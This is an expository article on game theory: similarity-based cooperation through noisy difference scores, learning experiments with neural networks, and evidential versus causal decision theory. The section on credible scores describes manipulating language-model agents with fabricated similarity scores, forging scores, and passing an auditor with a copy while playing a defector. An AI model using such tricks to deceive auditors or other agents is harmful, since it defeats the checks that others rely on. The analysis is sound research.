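If the lower threshold is a and the higher one is b, the player with the higher threshold cooperates when b − a plus the noise is at most b, that is, when the noise is at most a. That player's probability of cooperating therefore depends only on the opponent's threshold. Raising one's threshold above the opponent's doesn't make one more likely to cooperate, and it makes the opponent less likely to, so a player never gains by submitting the higher threshold. In the table, Column would get 2 instead of 1.25 by lowering its threshold from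 3/4 to 1/2.

However, a player might gain by submitting a lower threshold. When both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If Row instead submits 1 − δ, with δ at most 1/2, the distance becomes δ.

1. Row's policy cooperates if δ plus the noise is at most 1 − δ, so its probability of cooperating falls by 2δ. Row gains 2δ from the extra defections.
2. Column's policy cooperates if δ plus the noise is at most 1, so its probability of cooperating falls by δ. Row loses 3δ.
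3. Row's payoff changes from 3 to 3 − δ.

A larger cut is even worse, because Row's policy already defects all the time once δ reaches 1/2, while Column's keeps getting less cooperative. The pair of thresholds (1, 1) is therefore an equilibrium. With a gift of G, Row would lose Gδ instead of 3δ, so the argument holds only if G is at least 2. For smaller gifts, no pair of thresholds sustains cooperation in this example, although exact-match programs would sustain it for any G above 1.

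Proposition 1 covers the general case, where the noise is uniformly distributed between 0 and some limit w, and G is at least 2. Two thresholds form an equilibrium if and only if either both are 0 or less, so that both policies always defect, or they are equal, greater than 0 and at most w. With w = 1 and a shared threshold t, each player gets 1 + 2t in the standard game, so payoffs in the cooperative equilibria range from just above the mutual defection payoff of 1 to the full cooperation payoff of 3.

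The players still have to settle on one of these thresholds, just as users of exact-match programs have to settle on a text. But a near miss does little harm. Players who submit 0.95 and 1 get 2.95 and 2.75, whereas two exact-match programs that differ by one character get 1 each.

### What the noise does

Without the noise, policies that tolerate some difference could be exploited. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and the policies receive the exact distance. If Row switches to 0.4, the distance becomes 0.6, which is above Row's threshold but below Column's. Row's policy then defects while Column's cooperates, and Row gets 4. A player can exploit any positive threshold this way by submitting one just under half as high. The only safe shared threshold is 0, at which the policies cooperate only if they match exactly.

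With noise, a player who deviates even slightly loses some of the other's cooperation. When both thresholds are 1, some copies already produce readings close to the limit, so a small change pushes some readings over it. The same reasoning explains the upper limit in Proposition 1. A player with a threshold of w cooperates on every reading that a true copy could produce and on no higher one. If Column's threshold is higher than w, Row can deviate somewhat without losing any of Column's cooperation. For example, when Column's threshold is 2, Row gets 4 by submitting 1.

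In this example, more noise does not make cooperation harder. If the noise is ten times as large and both players multiply their thresholds by ten, every probability and payoff stays the same.

The shape of the noise does matter. Proposition 2 assumes that G = 2 and that the noise has a single peak and can fall in every interval, as normally distributed noise does. Two thresholds then form an equilibrium exactly when they are equal and no higher than the peak. If Row lowers its threshold by δ, Row's policy stops cooperating for noise values in a band of width 2δ below the old threshold, and Column's stops in the upper half of that band. With a gift of 2, Row doesn't gain from this as long as the lower half of the band is no more likely than the upper half. That holds below the peak, where higher noise values are more likely. With normal noise centred on 0, the best equilibrium therefore has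 both thresholds at 0, where each policy cooperates half the time and each player gets 1.5.

The larger gift of the standard game, G = 3, allows more cooperation. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to use a threshold of 1.5. Each policy then cooperates about 93% of the time, and each player gets about 2.87. No equilibrium has full cooperation, because normal noise has no upper limit. To be certain of cooperating with a copy of itself, a policy would have to cooperate at every possible reading, and the best reply to such a policy is to defect.

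These calculations don't require a player to treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Row chooses a threshold before the difference function runs, and lowering it *causes* Column's policy to receive a higher number. The people who submit the policies are playing an ordinary game, so ordinary equilibrium reasoning applies to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium concept without the submission stage, which raises the question of how a player who has already learned the score should reason.

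### Which outcomes a score can support

If the difference function always returns the same number, it carries no information, and the equilibria are those of the underlying game. These remain equilibria under every other difference function, because players can submit policies that ignore the number. Any other equilibrium requires a suitable function. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, in a folk theorem, that an outcome can be an equilibrium under some difference function if and only if it gives each player at least their minimax payoff.

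The proof is short.

1. Choose any outcome that meets the condition. Each player submits a threshold policy that plays its part of the outcome if the number is at most 1/2, and otherwise punishes the other player as severely as possible.
2. Let the difference function return 0 for this pair of policies, and 1 if either player replaces theirs.
3. A player who switches to another policy triggers the punishment and gets at most the minimax payoff, so switching doesn't help.
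4. In the other direction, any player can submit a policy that ignores the number and guarantees the minimax payoff. No equilibrium can give a player less.

This is Tennenholtz's folk theorem, except that the difference function makes the comparison instead of the programs. The function needs neither noise nor a graded scale, and a single bit of output is enough as long as both policies receive it.

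Block and Levine had reached related results for players who commit to a "code of conduct", a full description of how they and their opponents should play. In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* (Block and Levine, 2016), each player receives a private signal about the others' codes. When only some players receive informative signals, the players may also send public messages, and in equilibrium they truthfully share what they know. One application is to games that people play through computer programs. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) shows that even a weak signal can be enough for a result close to a folk theorem in repeated games.

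Like Tennenholtz's folk theorem, the folk theorem for difference functions permits very unequal outcomes. For example, the right function can support the outcome in which Row's policy tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate and Column's always cooperates, which gives Row 3.5 and Column 1.5. But that function is hard to call a measure of difference, because it has to return 0 for two policies that behave differently and 1 for two copies of Row's policy.

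### When the best equilibrium is an equal one

A second theorem shows that more reasonable measures exclude such outcomes. It concerns the best equilibria in threshold policies, meaning those where no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Under the conditions below, both players get the same payoff in any such equilibrium, so all the best equilibria have the same payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore cooperate with the same probability.

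The underlying game must be symmetric, and the measure must treat both players alike and give sensible results for copies. Oesterheld and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong when each of the less obvious conditions fails.

- The game must be additively separable, with one part of each payoff coming from each player's action, as in the standard game. Suppose instead that two players who refrain from defecting must also choose between two ways of cooperating, and get 3 and 1 if they choose differently. Similarity can stop them from defecting, but it doesn't settle who gets the 3, so there are two best equilibria.
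- No policy may look closer to a given policy than that policy's own copy does. The function in the folk theorem's proof breaks this rule when it returns 1 for two copies.
- Exchanging the two policies must leave the numbers' probabilities unchanged. In the counterexample, there is a generous way of cooperating, which gives the other player 3, and a stingier one, which gives 2. The function treats a stingy policy as close to a generous one if the stingy one is Row's, but not if it is Column's. In the only best equilibrium, Row gets 3 and Column gets 2.
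- Exchanging who receives which number must also leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose both players submit the same policy, and Row's always receives a correct reading, but Column's is wrongly told 10% of the time that the policies differ. Column's policy then defects by mistake in a tenth of games. Row gets 2.7 and Column 3.1, so the player with the worse information does better.
- High numbers must be uninformative. Whatever strategy a player wants to use, some policy must play it, or very nearly, while looking as different as possible to the opponent.

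The last condition is the least familiar, and a game with three actions shows why it is needed: a mild action, a selfish one that costs the other player 2, and a vicious one that costs the other player 5 and the player who uses it 1. The function returns 0 if the two policies ever use the same action, and 1 if they never do. Row submits a policy that acts selfishly if the number is 1 and viciously if it is 0. Column can avoid the vicious response only by always playing the mild action, which is its best reply. Row ends up with 1 and Column with −2. Row's policy can tell from a high number that Column is playing the mild action, and it uses that information to extort. When high numbers carry no information, a policy can't make its response to dissimilar opponents depend on what they do.

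The central step of the proof is that a player who gets less can copy the other's policy. In the unequal outcome above, Column gets 1.5. If Column submits a copy of Row's policy, the copies look at least as close as the original pair did, so both toss coins and each gets 2. The unequal pair is therefore not an equilibrium under a measure that favours copies. In another case of the full proof, the better-off player can copy the worse-off player's policy without lowering their own payoff, which produces another equilibrium that is better for the worse-off player. In the remaining cases, one player gains by changing policy in some other way. The unequal pair is not a best equilibrium in any of these cases.

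The theorem doesn't guarantee that a best equilibrium exists or, if one does, that it involves much cooperation. Mutual defection always remains an equilibrium.

### Teaching neural networks to use the score

In the threshold example, each policy is one number and cooperating is a single action. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to find out whether learning algorithms could discover such equilibria in a harder setting, so they needed a complicated game in which only the difference score could make cooperation possible. Most complicated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in machine learning allow repeated interaction, which can produce cooperation by itself. They therefore designed a one-shot game, the *high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma*.

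In the simplest form of the game, each player's action is a curve on a graph. One fixed curve represents cooperation and another represents defection. A player loses more the further their curve is from the defection curve, and the other player loses more the further it is from the cooperation curve. The second loss is weighted five times as heavily. Full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection gives each −5. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −6. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 5 and 6 subtracted from every payoff. In the experiment, each action was a function with ten inputs and three outputs, built from sine waves, so a policy had to learn a complicated pattern to cooperate.

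Each policy was a neural network with about 9,000 adjustable parameters. It took the ten inputs and the difference score. To compute the score, the experimenters gave both networks the same 50 test cases, each with a made-up difference value, and averaged the distance between their outputs. They then added noise of up to 0.1. Using made-up values in place of the real score let them compare the policies' behavior without causing a regress.

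The networks learned by *alternating best response*. One player's network adjusts its parameters in small steps to improve its payoff while the other's stays fixed, and then they swap roles. The experiment ran for 1,000 rounds, with 1,000 attempted steps per player in each round.

Networks that started from random parameters learned to defect. Over 26 runs, the average payoff was about −5.26, slightly below full defection, and in every run at least one player finished below −5. Oesterheld and colleagues attribute this to a bootstrapping problem. A policy that cooperates with similar policies and defects against the rest is a best reply to a copy of itself. But if the opponent doesn't yet reward similarity, the best reply is to defect, whatever the score. Neither network benefits from using the score until the other does, and because cooperating is complicated, neither is likely to start by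 chance.

Their solution was a short period of training before the two networks met, which they call *Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random*. Each network trains alone, without noise in the score, to maximise the sum of its payoffs against its own copy and against a network with random parameters. Any change to the network also changes its copy, so moving towards cooperation raises its payoff against the copy, while defecting raises its payoff against a random network. To do well against both, the network has to use the difference score to tell them apart. The name describes the intended result, but the method never labels either behaviour as correct. This training took 100 steps and about 30 seconds per network on a laptop, compared with about three hours for the main training.

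In all 28 runs with this pretraining, the networks learned to cooperate at low scores and to move towards defection as the score rose. During the main training that followed, 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, which is 56% of the way from full defection to full cooperation. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.19, and one player in the successful runs got only −4.85. Within a run, however, the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as one would expect from the theorem about equal payoffs.

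The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but the main training quickly removed much of this cooperation because a player could profitably abandon it. After pretraining, nearly half of small random changes to the parameters improved a player's payoff, so the networks were not in equilibrium. After the main training, none of 10,000 such changes to each network improved a player's payoff in all but one of the successful runs. In the remaining run, three did.

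A simplified model shows how much that might be. Suppose each policy's probability of cooperating falls linearly from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of a. The score is the average gap between the two policies over inputs from 0 to K, plus noise between 0 and w. Near-copies only receive scores from about 0 to w, so a player can defect more in that range and leave the rest of its policy unchanged. If this raises the average gap by Δ, three things happen.

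1. Both policies receive scores that are higher by Δ, so each cooperates less by Δ/a.
2. The deviator's policy cooperates less by up to a further KΔ/w, because it has packed the whole change into the range that matters.
3. The deviator gains Δ/a + KΔ/w from defecting and loses GΔ/a from the other's response.

A player doesn't gain from the deviation if 1 + aK/w is at most G. With G = 3, K = 0.2 and w = 0.1, a can be at most 1. When a = 1, each policy cooperates with its copy 95% of the time on average. A more gradual decline would mean more cooperation between copies, but players would then gain by deviating, so the cooperation wouldn't last. The pretraining does nothing to make the decline steep enough, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that it may produce policies that cooperate with opponents who are too different.

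They also point out that random networks are a poor substitute for real opponents. A network that can tell its copy from a random network may still be unable to tell a willing cooperator from a trained defector. In many other games, the best reply to a random opponent is a bad reply to a competent one.

As an alternative, Oesterheld and colleagues skipped pretraining and used Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, a method in which each network takes account of how its own changes will affect what the other learns next. This sometimes found similar policies, which shows that the bootstrapping problem can be overcome. But of 128 combinations of settings, only six produced cooperation in at least three out of five runs. The best of these produced cooperation in 12 of 20 further runs. The average payoff in those 12 was about −3.58, and in seven of them cooperation came and went during the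 last 5,000 steps.

### Where a credible score could come from

Both theorems and the experiment assume an honest difference score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator who wants the players to cooperate could compare the policies and announce the result, or that the players might notice that the same code base generated both policies. They conjecture that knowing two policies came from similar learning procedures could also work.

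A mediator needs access to both policies, but the players don't have to show them to each other. A company could let a trusted auditor examine its model without revealing the model to a competitor. The mediator must also make sure the policy it examined is the one that plays the game. Otherwise a player could submit a perfect copy for comparison and then play with a defector. The impostor in the Darwin Game did something similar when it kept the shared text but no longer ran it.

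Evidence of a common origin is easier to obtain, but also easier to abuse. The threshold equilibrium works because changing a policy also changes the score. If the score reflects only which code base a policy came from, a player can retrain their policy to defect without affecting the score. A shared origin therefore supports cooperation only to the extent that the players can't or won't change their policies afterwards.

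A defector can copy a label that players choose for themselves as easily as a code word. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a policy and one of 100 tags, and each policy receives the other player's tag. In every equilibrium, both players always defect. In computer simulations of evolving populations, players with the same tag sometimes cooperate, but this never lasts because defectors adopt the tag and take over the group. By then, cooperation may have started among players with another tag.

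A score based on behaviour is harder to fake, but someone has to choose which behaviour to compare. Kundu and colleagues note that the 2023 work left this question open. For pairs of language models, they counted how often both gave the same answers to 150 questions from each of four published tests. They also showed one model the other's answers and reasoning and asked it how similar the two models were. These methods could disagree sharply. On a test of expert knowledge, for example, the models often gave different answers but still judged themselves at least 62% similar.

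Kundu and colleagues argue that a score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about how the other player will act in the game. Agreement on exam questions may be weak evidence of that, and it gives the players the wrong incentive, because a model could match all of its opponent's answers and then defect without lowering its score. They also found that some language models cooperated based on scores they had been told came from random coin tosses, and they warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with made-up scores.

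In the straight-line model, a deviator can game an honest measure more subtly, by changing its policy only where the change barely affects the score. Its gain grows with K/w, the ratio of the range of scores that the measure covers to the range that occurs in play. A measure that tested the policies mainly on the scores they were likely to receive would leave less room for this. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the score from the outset as a measure of how similarly the policies make the present decision, which is much narrower than general resemblance.

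Cooperation can remain an equilibrium even if players can sometimes forge the similarity score. In a variant of the threshold example, every player tries to make the other's policy receive a 0, the reading that indicates a perfect match. The attempt succeeds with probability f. If it fails, the other policy receives its normal reading and the other player never learns of the attempt. Suppose both thresholds are 1. If Row switches to always defecting, Column's policy still cooperates whenever the forgery succeeds, so Row gets 1 + 3f. This is no more than the 3 Row gets from cooperating if f is at most 2/3. Lowering the threshold by less doesn't benefit Row either, because forgery reduces Row's gain and Row's loss in the same proportion.

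For a general gift G, f can be at most 1 − 1/G. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives the condition as G(1 − f) ≥ 0, which is always true and is probably a misprint for G(1 − f) ≥ 1. The same limit applies to ε for the grounded FairBot, because a policy that receives a forged 0 cooperates blindly, just as the grounded FairBot does with probability ε. The policy also loses as much against a committed defector as the grounded FairBot does. If half of all forgeries succeed, the defector gets 2.5 and the other player gets 0.5.

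## Whether similarity gives a deciding player a reason to cooperate

A player who submits a threshold policy can affect what the other policy does. Suppose instead that Row must choose an action in the standard game while Column chooses in another room. Row knows only that Column makes decisions in much the same way. Whatever Column does, Row gets 1 more by defecting. But if Column will almost certainly do what Row does, Row can expect about 3 after cooperating and about 1 after defecting. Theorists disagree about which of these facts should settle Row's choice.

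### Hofstadter's superrational players

Howard designed his self-recognising program without settling whether Rapoport's argument for cooperation was sound. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, defends a similar argument in detail. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends, offering each a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. The friends could not consult each other, and each gave a single answer for all nineteen games. Hofstadter hoped they would reason like this:

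1. All the players face the same problem, and each decides by reasoning alone.
2. A valid argument compels everyone who understands it. So if reasoning settles the question, it gives every player the same answer.
3. Therefore either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
4. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.
5. Each player should therefore cooperate.

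Hofstadter supports the second step with an example from arithmetic. Two children in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without any contact. If one of them first writes 49 and then corrects it, she also revises her belief about what the other child wrote, without imagining that her correction changed it. Similarly, if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes, a player who switches from D to C should now expect to find Cs inside, even though the switch didn't change their answers.

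The players must also rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Hofstadter calls such players *superrational*. This regress looks like Yudkowsky's regress of conditions, and Hofstadter also uses symmetry to end it, since a player only has to ask which choice would be better if everyone made it.

The question also applies when players choose at random. If both players in the standard game cooperate with probability p, each gets 1 + 2p on average, so they do best by always cooperating. In another of Hofstadter's examples, twenty people can each send a telegram, and a person who sends one wins a billion dollars if nobody else does. Superrational players would each send one with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that somebody wins. They can't do better by picking one sender, because nothing distinguishes them from each other.

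The argument is weakest between its last two steps. Someone who thinks reason favours defection can accept that all rational players will reach the same conclusion, and infer that they will all defect. To conclude that they should cooperate, players must treat "everyone cooperates" and "everyone defects" as their own options. Hofstadter concedes that "choice" is a misleading word here, because the players are working out an answer, as the children do when they divide 507 by 13. But children don't do division by asking which answer would be best if everyone reached it, which is how the players are supposed to decide.

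Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors got $43 each and cooperators $15. One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and correctly expected six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that defecting would pay better against that many, but he didn't consider that the others, if they were like him, might make the same final calculation.

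### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Philosophers have argued about the same conflict in *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, yet players who take only the opaque box usually get the $1 million.

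Several authors, including Steven Brams in 1975, had connected this puzzle with the Prisoner's Dilemma before the philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the $1,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, this is the standard game with a gift of G = 1,000. Lewis then showed that Newcomb's problem doesn't require everything in its usual story.

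1. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could support one.
3. Simulation is the clearest example of such a process. Someone could put a replica of the player in the same situation and see whether it takes the thousand.
4. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

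David Lewis claimed that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, in which each prisoner is an imperfect predictor of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ significantly. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, rejects Bermúdez's argument and defends Lewis's claim.

The two decision theories give different advice in both puzzles. Let x be the probability that Column cooperates given that Row does, and y the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects. *Evidential decision theory* uses these conditional probabilities, so it compares

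cooperating: Gx  with defecting: Gy + 1.

Row should cooperate if x − y is greater than 1/G. Against an exact copy, x is 1 and y is 0, so in the standard game Row cooperates because cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1.

*Causal decision theory* holds that Row's choice can't change the probability that Column cooperates. If that probability is c, cooperating is worth Gc and defecting is worth Gc + 1. So, under this theory, Row should defect however similar the players are. Lewis accepted this conclusion even for players who are certain that they will decide alike.

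Two copies that follow Lewis's advice to defect get 1 each, while two that follow the evidential advice to cooperate get 3 each. One-boxers likewise tend to end up richer in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis holds that players have no choice between taking the million and leaving it, because it is either already there or not. By the same reasoning, Row never has a choice between 3 and 1. Column either gives Row 3 or doesn't, and Row can only decide whether to add 1.

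Similarity no longer gives Row an evidential reason to cooperate once Row knows what Column has done. Suppose Row opens Column's envelope and finds a C. Column's cooperation is now certain whatever Row does, so x and y are both 1. Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, and even evidential decision theory recommends defecting. Successfully predicting Column's action can remove the reason to cooperate in the same way, and other evidence about a player can weaken it. Oesterheld observes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that people usually have such evidence, which makes what they learn from their own choices less important.

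### What a link between choices requires

Defenders of cooperation accept that Row's choice doesn't cause Column's. Leslie (1991) proposes the word "quasi-causing" for bringing something about through an exact double. If my double lives in the other half of a perfectly symmetrical universe and I want a bird killed there, I only have to throw a stone at the corresponding bird here. Leslie considers this as good as causation for practical purposes. Lewis could grant that a stone will fly in both halves and still deny that this gives a player a reason to throw one. Better evidence of similarity can't resolve this disagreement, because a causal player defects even when the match is perfect.

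A second objection is that believing the players' choices are linked doesn't link them. Suppose Column always cooperates, and Row cooperates because it believes that Column's choice mirrors its own. Row gets 3 but could have had 4 by defecting. If Column always defects, the same mistake gives Row 0. Similarly, suppose a causal player and an evidential player are told that they are certain to decide alike, and both believe it. The causal player defects and the evidential player cooperates, so the belief is false.

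One reply is that players can only act on their beliefs, and a reasonable belief may turn out to be false. Two players might also reach the same beliefs in different ways and then apply the same decision rule. If each knows this about the other, an evidential player has a reason to cooperate. It may therefore be rational for Row to cooperate, but this doesn't establish that the players' choices are linked. That depends on whether the reasons that would have led Row to defect would have led Column to defect too.

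A record of matching choices may not show this. If two players have always defected, their choices have matched every time, but there is no example of what one does when the other cooperates. Row can't estimate x from that record, and needs x to work out what cooperating is worth.

Another problem is that near-copies may differ in the one respect that matters. Lewis allows a replica to be as unlike a person as a scale model or beads on an abacus, provided that it matches the person in whatever bears on the decision. Conversely, a player could resemble Row in almost every way but have one extra rule, to exploit its near-copies. Even two players with the same rule may act differently if they have different information. Suppose both cooperate only when they are told that the similarity is above 50%. If Row is told that they are 90% similar and Column is told 10%, Row will cooperate and Column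 will defect.

The evidential case can hold despite some of these differences. Lewis averages the probability that the replica matches a player who takes the thousand and the probability that it matches one who declines. With his payoffs, declining has the higher evidential value if this average is above 50.05%. The threshold is this low because the million is worth a thousand times as much as the thousand.

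With more players, even a weak correlation between their choices can be enough to give a player reason to cooperate. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, each of twenty participants can either give $2 to every other participant or take $5. Cooperating has the higher evidential value if it raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. In one variant, the organiser has chosen people who think alike about strange decision problems, instead of people who are all highly rational. The argument then doesn't depend on Hofstadter's premise that reason compels a single answer. As Lewis points out, two players can also be alike because they are irrational in the same way.

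A player's own doubts are also evidence that similar players have doubts. Hofstadter describes a game his friend Bob Wolf invented, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. If the others decide independently, refraining pays better on average only if each has at least an 89% chance of refraining. In what Hofstadter calls "reverberant doubt", a player who wavers slightly may infer that everyone is wavering, find this alarming, and waver more.

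### Two readings of the same score

If Row accepts the evidential comparison and learns that Column is "60% similar", Row still has to decide what to assume about the other 40% of cases.

On the *independent reading*, Column does what Row does with probability s, and otherwise makes its own choice. The simplest assumption is that Column defects when it makes its own choice. Cooperating then gives Row a payoff of G with probability s and otherwise 0, an average of sG. Defecting always gives Row 1, because Column defects in both cases. Cooperating is better on average if s is above 1/G, which is 1/3 in the standard game.

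This threshold doesn't depend on whether Column defects when it chooses for itself. If Column cooperates with probability q in those cases, Row's expected payoff rises by (1 − s)Gq whether Row cooperates or defects, so the comparison between sG and 1 stays the same.

On the *opposite reading*, Column matches Row with probability s and otherwise does the opposite. Cooperating still gives Row sG on average. Defecting gives Row 1 if Column matches and G + 1 if it doesn't, which averages G + 1 − sG. Row therefore does better by cooperating only if s is above (G + 1)/(2G), which is 2/3 in the standard game.

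Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, use the opposite reading in a theory called subjective expected relative similarity. A player estimates the probability that both will make the same choice and compares it with a threshold calculated from the payoffs. With the usual letters for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is

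(T − S)/(T − S + R − P),

where T is the payoff for defecting alone, S for cooperating alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. In the standard game this is 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Lewis's formula for the average reliability gives the same value.

The theory also covers other games. There are 78 types of two-player, two-action game that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. Fischer and Savranevski count 57 in which perceived similarity can change at least one player's choice.

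The two readings give very different advice at intermediate scores in the standard game:

| Score | Cooperating, either reading | Defecting, independent reading | Defecting, opposite reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **33⅓%** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **50%** | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **66⅔%** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **90%** | 2.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| **100%** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the score is 50%, Row should cooperate on the independent reading, because Column will copy Row half the time. On the opposite reading, Column is equally likely to cooperate whatever Row does, so the score gives Row no reason to cooperate. A score of 0% means that Column's choice is unconnected to Row's on the independent reading, but that Column always does the opposite of what Row does on the opposite reading.

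Both thresholds come from the evidential condition that x − y must exceed 1/G. On the independent reading, x − y equals s. On the opposite reading, x is s and y is 1 − s, so the difference is 2s − 1. An agreement rate of 75% on the opposite reading therefore gives the same difference as a score of 50% on the independent one.

Anyone who reports a score should therefore say what it measures. If it is the rate at which two players give the same answer to two-option questions, two coin-tossers would score 50% even though their choices are unconnected, so it would be a mistake to treat that score as a half-strength link. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the reasoning of language models, although most models that used the score in this way assumed that a non-matching player would choose independently.

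### An equilibrium for similar players

A player can use these calculations to decide how to respond to a score. Kundu and colleagues also define a stable outcome for several players who all reason this way, called a *similarity equilibrium*. The game must be symmetric, and all the players start with the same strategy s, which may involve random choices. For each pair of players i and j, bᵢⱼ is the probability, from i's point of view, that j will make the same change if i changes strategy.

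When player i considers switching from s to s′, they expect each other player j to switch to s′ with probability bᵢⱼ and to keep playing s otherwise. The original outcome is a similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain from any such switch. This is a version of the independent reading in which a player who doesn't match keeps playing s.

In the standard game with similarity b, the definition gives the following results:

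1. If both players cooperate and Row considers defecting, Row expects 1 with probability b and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3b. Mutual cooperation is stable if this is at most 3, so b must be at least 1/3.
2. If both defect and Row considers cooperating, Row expects 3 with probability b and 0 otherwise. Mutual defection is stable if 3b is at most 1, so b must be at most 1/3.
3. Above 1/3, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium, and below 1/3, mutual defection is the only one. At exactly 1/3, both players can cooperate with any shared probability.

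Mutual defection was always an equilibrium with threshold policies. Here, Row treats its own change of mind as evidence that Column is changing its mind too, so sufficiently similar players can move away from mutual defection together.

If every similarity is 0, each player assumes that the others will keep their strategies even if she changes hers, and the similarity equilibria are the Nash equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. If every similarity is 1, each player assumes that the others will switch with her, and the equilibria are the outcomes with the highest payoff among those in which everyone uses the same strategy. These may still be worse than outcomes in which the players act differently. In Hofstadter's telegram game, for example, twenty exact copies have a 38% chance of winning the prize, while a group that could appoint a sender would always win it.

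Kundu and colleagues also prove a bound for players who are close to being exact copies. Suppose there are n players, every pair has similarity b, and R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In a similarity equilibrium, each player's payoff is at most

R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

below what they would get from the best shared strategy. The proof considers a switch to that strategy. All the other players join in with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and if they don't, the player who switched loses at most R compared with everyone switching.

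The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. At a similarity of 90%, the possible shortfall is 10% of R for two players and 61% for ten. Ten players need a similarity of about 99% to keep the shortfall below 9% of R.

The bound describes the worst case, and cooperation is much easier to justify in some games. In one three-player game, each player can put 1 unit into a common pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each contribution takes 1 unit from the contributor and gives every player, including the contributor, 0.5. If the similarity is b, a player who contributes expects 2b additional contributions from the others. The player gets back 0.5 + b on average, so contributing is worthwhile if b is above 1/2. When b is 1/2, both of the others would join in only a quarter of the time, but a contribution from just one of them still helps.

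### Games with no similarity equilibrium

Every symmetric game with two players and two actions has a similarity equilibrium if the players agree on how similar they are. A symmetric two-player game with three actions may not have one. Kundu and colleagues give an example like rock, paper, scissors, in which a winner gets 2, a loser gets −2, and players who choose the same action get 1 each.

Let b be strictly between 0 and 1. If both players always choose rock, a player who switches to paper gets 1 with probability b and 2 otherwise, so they average more than the 1 they would get by staying with rock. The same problem arises if both always choose paper or both always choose scissors. If both players choose each action a third of the time, each averages 1/3. A player who switches to always choosing rock still averages 1/3 if the other doesn't follow, but gets 1 if the other does, so any positive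 similarity makes the switch attractive. Kundu and colleagues prove that other random strategies fail as well.

The Traveler's Dilemma has no equilibrium over a narrower range. Two sellers each choose a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.

1. Suppose both sellers charge the same price p, above 2. A seller who undercuts by 1 gets p − 1 if the other follows and p + 1 otherwise. This is a gain on average if b is below 1/2.
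2. Suppose both charge 2. A seller who raises the price to 5 gets 5 if the other follows and 0 otherwise. This is a gain on average if b is above 2/5.
3. If b is between 2/5 and 1/2, each shared price therefore gives a seller some reason to change it. Shared random strategies aren't stable either, so there is no similarity equilibrium.

More similarity does eventually help, because when similarity is above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 5. But when it is between 2/5 and 1/2, under the theory, there is no shared strategy that both sellers would want to keep. By contrast, every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium.

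Kundu and colleagues present the similarity equilibrium mainly as a model of how language models decide. To use it as advice, a player needs at least some sympathy for evidential reasoning. A player who reasons causally would reject its central assumption, because changing your own strategy doesn't cause anyone else to change theirs.

### Kantian and dependency equilibria

In John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium* (2010), players also consider changing strategy together. In its simplest form, each player asks which strategy they would want everyone to follow. This leads to the same outcome as a similarity equilibrium between exact copies, but players can ask the question on moral grounds without believing that others will copy them. Martin Gardner, one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, mentioned "the Kantian imperative" as a reason to cooperate, but he defected in the end.

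Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium* assigns a probability to every combination of the players' actions instead of starting from a fixed similarity score, so each player's action can be evidence about the others'. In equilibrium, no action has a higher expected payoff than one the player might take, given what each action indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium in the standard game because a player who considers defecting may expect the other to defect too. Mutual defection is also one if each player expects the other to defect regardless of their own action.

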